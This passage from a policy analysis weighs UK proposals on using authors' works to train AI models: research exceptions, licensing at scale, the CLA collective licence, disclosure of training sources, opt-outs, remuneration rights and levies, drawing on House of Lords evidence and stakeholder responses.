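EARE asks for much more than its evidence supports. Its examples are about medicine, climate and energy, and none of them requires a chatbot company to have free use of novels. EARE argues that it has to go this far because nobody can cleanly separate research from commerce. It adds that models will be biased if developers use only old, out-of-copyright works or the catalogues of a few large owners. That is a fair concern, though more licensing by more kinds of authors would also help.

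OpenUK accepts that creators need support but calls royalties an outdated way to fund them and wants a new model, which it does not describe. Keller makes a more careful case for Option 3, arguing that most works online have no owner actively managing them, so requiring a licence for all data mining would leave many routine users with nobody to ask for permission. COMMUNIA (2025), which also campaigns for access to knowledge, similarly wants a general exception for scientific research and would accept an opt-out for some commercial mining.

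Libraries focused on research, and the Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance asked the government to keep section 29A open to everyone and extend it to partnerships between public bodies and companies. Wikimedia, an open-knowledge group, said that people may use its material for machine learning but that attribution is a core principle of its licences. The Society also asks for credit, so the two agree on this point.

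These groups disagree with techUK on some points. techUK wants disclosure rules to be proportionate and warns against unnecessary burdens, whereas OpenUK says the cost would be minimal because software that copies a page for training can log the address at the same time. OpenUK would make the exception conditional on full disclosure of sources. A log of addresses would not show who owns each work, but authors could use it to look for their own. EARE and OpenUK also reject Option 3, techUK's fallback.

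Not all researchers want free commercial training. In its *response to the Public Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the academic network Responsible AI UK criticised the opt-out as a burden on self-employed creators, but also wanted to protect exceptions for research, libraries and teaching.

### Can the Society accept a wider research exception?

The Society does not appear to have answered the research argument in public. The government's report quotes the Society's consultation response once, on how uncertainty was harming the market for licences. Ganley's view that copyright law needs no changes implies keeping section 29A but not widening it.

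ALCS comes closest to replying when it says that text and data mining is distinct from training generative AI because lawmakers defined mining before generative AI became widespread. The European Writers' Council's *EWC urges UK Government* (2025) likewise says that people misinterpret mining as covering AI use. The timing is a weak argument, since laws often apply to later inventions, and a Hamburg court has already applied the EU's mining exception to the assembly of a training dataset. The technique doesn't separate the two either, because a scientist may adapt a language model to analyse medical papers. The model's purpose is a better basis for the distinction.

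If the line is drawn there, much of what researchers want is compatible with the Society's demands. If one university shares a dataset with another for the same non-commercial study, no author loses a sale or a commission. Spin-outs are harder to reconcile with them. A drug discovery model does not compete with novelists, but ALCS says there is already a working market in licences for commercial mining, and academic authors and publishers could lose income from it. Baroness Keeley, responding to the government in May 2026, asked ministers to rule out a commercial research exception because it would weaken the incentive to license.

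CREATe's scheme is meant to satisfy both sides. Companies could do research freely but would need licences before selling anything, and authors would have a right to a share of the licence fees that publishers negotiate. RELX, which publishes journals, proposed a similar licensing requirement in its response to the government. It asked for guidance saying that anyone who commercialises a model trained under section 29A must first license the works.

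Authors could refuse only after the model had been trained, when respecting a refusal could mean retraining the model or not releasing it. Developers would press hard for a rule that let them pay instead, and under that rule authors who object on principle would lose their veto.

It is also hard to say when academic research becomes commercial use, a problem the Law Society of Scotland (2025) raised. A company might release a model for free, and people might use it instead of hiring a translator, even before anyone has sold anything.

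OpenAI was a non-profit in 2018, when it trained its first GPT model on about 7,000 self-published books. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensing and runs Fairly Trained, told the Lords in December 2025 that this might have been acceptable. CREATe's scheme would probably have allowed the experiment but required licences for the commercial models that followed. The scheme would protect authors only if each new model needed its own licences and a company could not turn a research model into a product without paying for the books used to train it.

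In March 2026 the government suggested a narrower exception for science and research, which could exclude general-purpose models and any model whose output competes with the works it was trained on. Such an exception would not weaken the Society's case against chatbot developers. But the government promised only to gather more evidence, and the chair of the Commons culture committee complained in a letter of 13 October 2026 that the government had still not said what regulatory action it would take.

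## Whether permission and payment can work for millions of works

If Parliament adopted the rule the Society wants, developers would have to find the copyright owners, agree terms and pay them. Witnesses from three technology trade bodies told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025 that this is impractical at the scale of a large model. Their objections are much stronger for web pages than for books.

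### Finding the owners

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something down, so there is no official list of who owns what. Ali of the Startup Coalition said that developers have no register to check their data against. Sinclair of CCIA added that a single work can contain several copyrights. Viscount Colville, who works in television, replied that clearing rights there is also complicated, but channels have to do it anyway. Sinclair answered that nobody could clear the rights for billions or perhaps trillions of sources.

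He is probably right about the open web, where many old blogs and forum posts have owners nobody can trace. Walker of techUK gave the example of blurry photographs, which are worthless to almost everyone but help train the vision systems of self-driving cars.

A developer working under an opt-in rule needs only a list of the works it has licensed, not a register of every work. The rule's main drawback is that the developer must leave out everything else. That could be a serious loss for a general-purpose model, and the Society does not appear to have said what should happen to pages whose owners cannot be found.

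Books are easier, because most have an identifiable publisher and an ISBN. The difficulty is deciding whether the author or the publisher can sell the right to train on them. Ganley says the right belongs to the author. ALCS, the authors' collecting society, argues against assuming that old contracts cover training, because nobody had thought of it when the authors signed. The University of Sheffield's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and your rights as an academic author* advises authors to ask what share the publisher keeps, and whether they will be paid once or for each deal. A publisher can avoid the dispute by asking its authors for permission, as HarperCollins did.

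Permission and payment are hardest to arrange for pictures, which matters to the Society's illustrators. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for visual artists, pointed out that the same image may appear on a book cover, inside the book and in somebody else's photograph of a gallery.

### What a page and a book are worth

Sinclair also told the Lords that any individual piece of content on the web is worth "in effect, zero" to a model. An invented example shows how far that argument goes. Suppose developers paid £100 million a year into a pool for authors and publishers:

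| What the pool pays for | Equal share of £100 million |
| --- | --- |
| 1 billion web pages | 10p a page |
| 500,000 books | £200 a book |

Finding the owner of one web page and paying them would cost far more than the 10p they would receive. Even a pool ten times as large would pay only £1 a page, so the objection is very strong for scattered pages with unknown owners.

This argument is weaker when one owner has many pages, because the cost of making payments depends mostly on the number of people being paid. In the same example, a freelance journalist with 2,000 articles online would get £200, and a newspaper with 5 million pages would get £500,000.

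Paying £200 for a book is quite practical. ALCS's *Your distribution questions answered* (2026) announced a payment of £12,427,914 to 31,569 members that September, an average of about £394 each. This was the smaller of its two yearly distributions, and most of the money came from retransmitted programmes, photocopied books and visual contributions. ALCS says it has paid out £750 million in total. British authors therefore already have a system for paying modest sums to many people.

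But £200 would add less than 3% to the £7,000 median income that Ganley cited, even before the publisher took a share. The objectors are wrong that paying book authors must be impractical, but the payments could easily be too small to change whether anyone can afford to write.

Sinclair's claim that a page is worth nothing is also true of most single novels, since a model trained on one fewer would hardly differ. But novels may still have value together, just as a music subscription does even though a listener wouldn't cancel it over one missing song. The way to get a price is to sell many works together, provided the buyer cannot take them for free.

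### Who gets the deals

In her evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ganley replied that publishing already has the licences it needs. HarperCollins and academic publishers have sold training rights, and individual authors can use a collective licence, which covers many rights holders at once. She said there was a lack of AI companies willing to negotiate.

Newton-Rex, the licensing campaigner, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December that HarperCollins had been licensing books for $5,000 each. The Bartz settlement also involved payment per book, though for piracy rather than licensing. *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*, from the collecting society Publishers' Licensing Services, puts known revenue from AI data licensing at $3.2 billion since 2023.

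Ali objected that these deals are mostly between large publishers and large developers, for undisclosed sums. At HarperCollins's price, 10,000 books would cost $50 million, which few start-ups could afford. She also said that start-ups had approached smaller rights holders and got no answer, because the rights holders were holding out for deals with bigger companies. Ali named no examples, but if she is right, some rights holders, as well as developers, are refusing to negotiate.

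Newton-Rex said he knew of investors who had refused to back companies because they licensed their training data and would have to compete with others that didn't. A licensing requirement would help those companies, but only if it also applied to their foreign rivals.

Start-ups need not pay in advance. Stability AI licensed 800,000 songs in return for a share of revenue when Newton-Rex worked there. Under such a deal, a start-up pays little until it sells something.

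The deals are weaker evidence for the Society than Ganley suggested. Selhi distinguished buying content from buying a copyright licence. A developer may pay for high-quality files and good descriptions of them while believing that it needs no permission to train. DACS offered AI companies about 200,000 images, including a few from the Andy Warhol Foundation that were available nowhere else. None of the companies wanted to pay, and Selhi thought this was because they expected to get such content for free.

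It is also unclear whether the market is moving towards the Society's members. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly has logged 99 AI licensing deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them. PLS's account of its autumn conference lists news, academic journals, medical literature, reference works, and multilingual and local-language text as the material in strongest demand, and does not list novels, poetry or memoirs.

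### The British collective licence

The scheme meant to bring smaller authors and publishers into this market comes from the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), a not-for-profit body that has sold blanket copying licences for 40 years. Its owners are ALCS, PLS and two visual artists' societies, DACS and PICSEL.

ALCS and PLS agreed to the new licence in April 2025, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The CLA planned to launch it in the third quarter of that year, but publishers could not start signing up until March 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, and Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* describe how it should work:

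1. A publisher opts in through PLS. Taking part is voluntary, and the publisher need not already be a PLS member.
2. The publisher chooses which works to include and what buyers may do with them. They may train a model, fine-tune an existing one on narrower material, or let a model look up the works while it answers questions, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation.
3. The publisher supplies the works to an online store that the CLA has built.
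4. An AI company pays a fee and gets access to the works on set terms.
5. The collecting societies pass the money back to rights holders.

The third step fixes a problem that Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers had described to the Lords. Collecting societies had permission to license their members' works but no copies to supply, so developers preferred to deal with publishers. The CLA also offers buyers "indemnity protection", which should appeal to companies worried about lawsuits.

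The licence covers text only. DACS and PICSEL have stayed out because they cannot tell whether a developer took an image from a publication or from somewhere else, so the Society's illustrators are not yet included. PLS represents over 4,500 publishers and ALCS about 130,000 authors, but those figures count everyone who could benefit, whether or not they have joined.

The division of fees between authors and publishers is not public. Neither Wiggin's account nor the CLA's product page gives a split, or a rule for dividing the money among books. It is unclear what happens if a publisher wants to include a book and its author doesn't. When ALCS surveyed 13,574 authors before the licence existed, about 81% said they would welcome a collective arrangement, but 72% wanted to be able to opt out of it, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*.

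No developer appears to have bought the licence by late 2026. In March the CLA was in early discussions with AI companies. In the autumn PLS still called collective licensing a "possible route" for publishers and named no customer. Serena Dederding of the CLA told the Lords she saw particular interest from organisations wanting small models for their own business. The first buyers may therefore not be the chatbot developers that anger the Society's members.

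Yahoo has signed up to a different collective licence, run by the Internet Licensing Collective, for AI search, as Guaglione (2026) reported on 12 November in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab item with the same headline, quotes the collective's method for sharing fees, which takes into account how much of a publisher's content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. The CLA will probably need a cruder formula because, although a search product can count the pages it retrieves, it is hard to measure how much one novel contributed to a trained model.

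ALCS has worried that an incomplete licence would "add weight" to the companies' claim that licensing is too difficult. ALCS considered asking the government for an extended collective licence, which would also cover authors who have not joined it, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright Licensing*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Denmark has approved one for data mining and AI tools. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* describes this model as the most balanced compromise but warns that the details will be difficult.

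An extended licence would give developers far more works under one agreement. But authors outside ALCS would have to ask ALCS to exclude their books, so for them the licence would be an opt-out with payment. The Society would find it hard to support such a licence while insisting on permission every time.

### Disclosing the sources

Ganley hopes that compulsory disclosure will force developers to negotiate if they won't do so willingly. Sinclair said that disclosing every source would be the "largest regulatory disclosure in history". Ali said start-ups could not afford to store the information and make it searchable.

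Newton-Rex had told the Lords a week earlier that developers already keep records of where they got their data, because they expect to train another model later. OpenAI, for instance, published the top 1,000 web domains behind GPT-2. He wants developers to disclose enough for others to rebuild the dataset: the archives they used, the web addresses they visited and when, and their rules for filtering the data. Sinclair said this view came from someone who hadn't thought through what a legal duty would involve.

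Newton-Rex is persuasive about keeping the records, though publishing them in a form authors can use would cost more. The task is much smaller for books. A developer that used 500,000 books could publish a list of titles that would fit on any laptop and that an author could search in seconds.

Walker warned about trade secrets. If Britain required disclosure and the US did not, he said, a company's lawyers would tell it to train in the US. Newton-Rex thinks the companies' real fear is being sued, and says they mostly use the same data. A consultant needed only an afternoon to list the music datasets that Stability AI could probably get. But the filtering rules Newton-Rex wants published may well be valuable, even if the sources are familiar. Selhi would accept confidential disclosure to the bodies that negotiate licences, but Newton-Rex objects that individual authors would then have no way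 to check.

Sinclair also feared that a public list would help people poison a model by planting harmful text where its developer will collect it. This worry is reasonable for web pages, which their owners can change, but hardly for books already in print. A duty to list only books would avoid most of these objections and still give many of the Society's members what they need, but it would leave out journalists and illustrators whose work is on the web.

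Walker asked why authors need such detail when American companies have agreed large deals without it. The reason is probably that a big publisher can negotiate over its whole catalogue, while an author usually has to show that a developer used a particular book. An author who could show that might go to the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court. Lewis Silkin's *Creative society letters to AI companies* (2024) reports that the Creators' Rights Alliance recommends this route. The copying would still need to have happened in Britain.

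### Leaving it to authors to object

techUK and CCIA would accept an opt-out instead. The usual tool is robots.txt, a text file on a website that tells automated visitors, called crawlers, which pages to leave alone. It can name individual crawlers, but it relies on them to obey. Ali called it "crawl or no crawl", because a site that wants to appear in search results may not be able to refuse training separately.

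Newer tools are more precise. Sinclair said that Google and Apple give websites extra choices about how the two companies use their content. Tobitt mentioned Really Simple Licensing, a standard from a coalition of news publishers for controlling AI use and charging for it. Tobitt also mentioned companies such as Cloudflare and TollBit that help publishers block unlicensed crawlers. Sinclair cited a Reuters Institute finding that 48% of news publishers were already blocking OpenAI's crawler in 2023.

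These tools protect websites, but an author's work often appears on sites run by other people. Newton-Rex also composes choral music, and choirs buy his scores, perform them and sometimes broadcast the recordings without asking him first, so he has no chance to mark the recordings as off limits. A novelist has the same problem with a pirated copy or a long extract on a fan's blog.

Many people also never object. Newton-Rex once ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of those eligible used it. He thinks the others missed the email or did not understand what was at stake. Some may not have minded, and he is a campaigner who did not name the company. Even so, the contrast with the 48% of news publishers suggests that organisations with technical staff can opt out much more easily than individuals can. Selhi said that some artists make 1,000 or 2,000 images a day and would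 have to reserve the rights to each one.

Even CREATe, which wants wider research rights, finds opt-outs hard to implement. For an opt-out to protect a book everywhere, developers would have to recognise each copy and check whether the author had objected. That would require something like the register that Ali says does not exist. Wolters Kluwer mentions a call for the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs centrally. Such a service would make objecting easier, but authors would still have to know about it, and it could not remove their books from models already trained on them.

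Because there is no register, developers lose data under an opt-in and authors lose control under an opt-out. An opt-out suits the open web better because most owners there will never answer a request, but that doesn't justify applying it to books whose publishers are easy to find.

### Paying authors who cannot refuse

Other schemes would pay authors without asking each one for permission. CREATe's remuneration right would give authors a share of publishers' licence fees. This would protect an author who had signed away the training right in an old contract, but it would not by itself let that author refuse to have their work used for training. The publisher could still choose to turn a developer down.

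BILETA, the British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association, goes further and recommends a broad exception for data mining, with a levy on people who use AI systems to generate creative work that competes with the original. Collecting societies would share out the money. BILETA takes the idea from countries such as Germany that charge a levy on high-tech equipment. In the invented example above, a levy of £10 a year on 10 million British users would fill the £100 million pool.

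The levy's large advantage over the Society's plan is that developers could not avoid it by moving training to Virginia, because Britain could collect it from users in Britain wherever they had trained the model. Nobody would have to trace every page, because the collecting societies could use a rough formula, perhaps based on sales or library loans.

Deciding who has to pay would be difficult, since people use the same chatbot to write short stories and office memos. The amount paid would also depend on politics. In ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, said she understood authors' concern that the public fund for library loans had not grown. Her committee recommended a levy on devices in 2024, but the government has still not adopted one, although more than 50 countries have similar schemes.

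CREATe's right and BILETA's levy would meet the Society's demand for payment but not its demand for consent. An author who mainly wants income might do better from a levy than from a right to refuse that does not apply abroad. A translator who does not want to help train her replacement would get a small payment but could not refuse the use of her work.

The Society does not seem to have taken a public position on either scheme. Davis's October 2026 report on the Society's call to enforce copyright law doesn't mention a levy or remuneration right. The Creators' Rights Alliance insists on the right to refuse on ethical grounds, which BILETA's exception would remove. In the ALCS survey, 96% of authors made fair payment a condition of training on their work, and 91% required permission.
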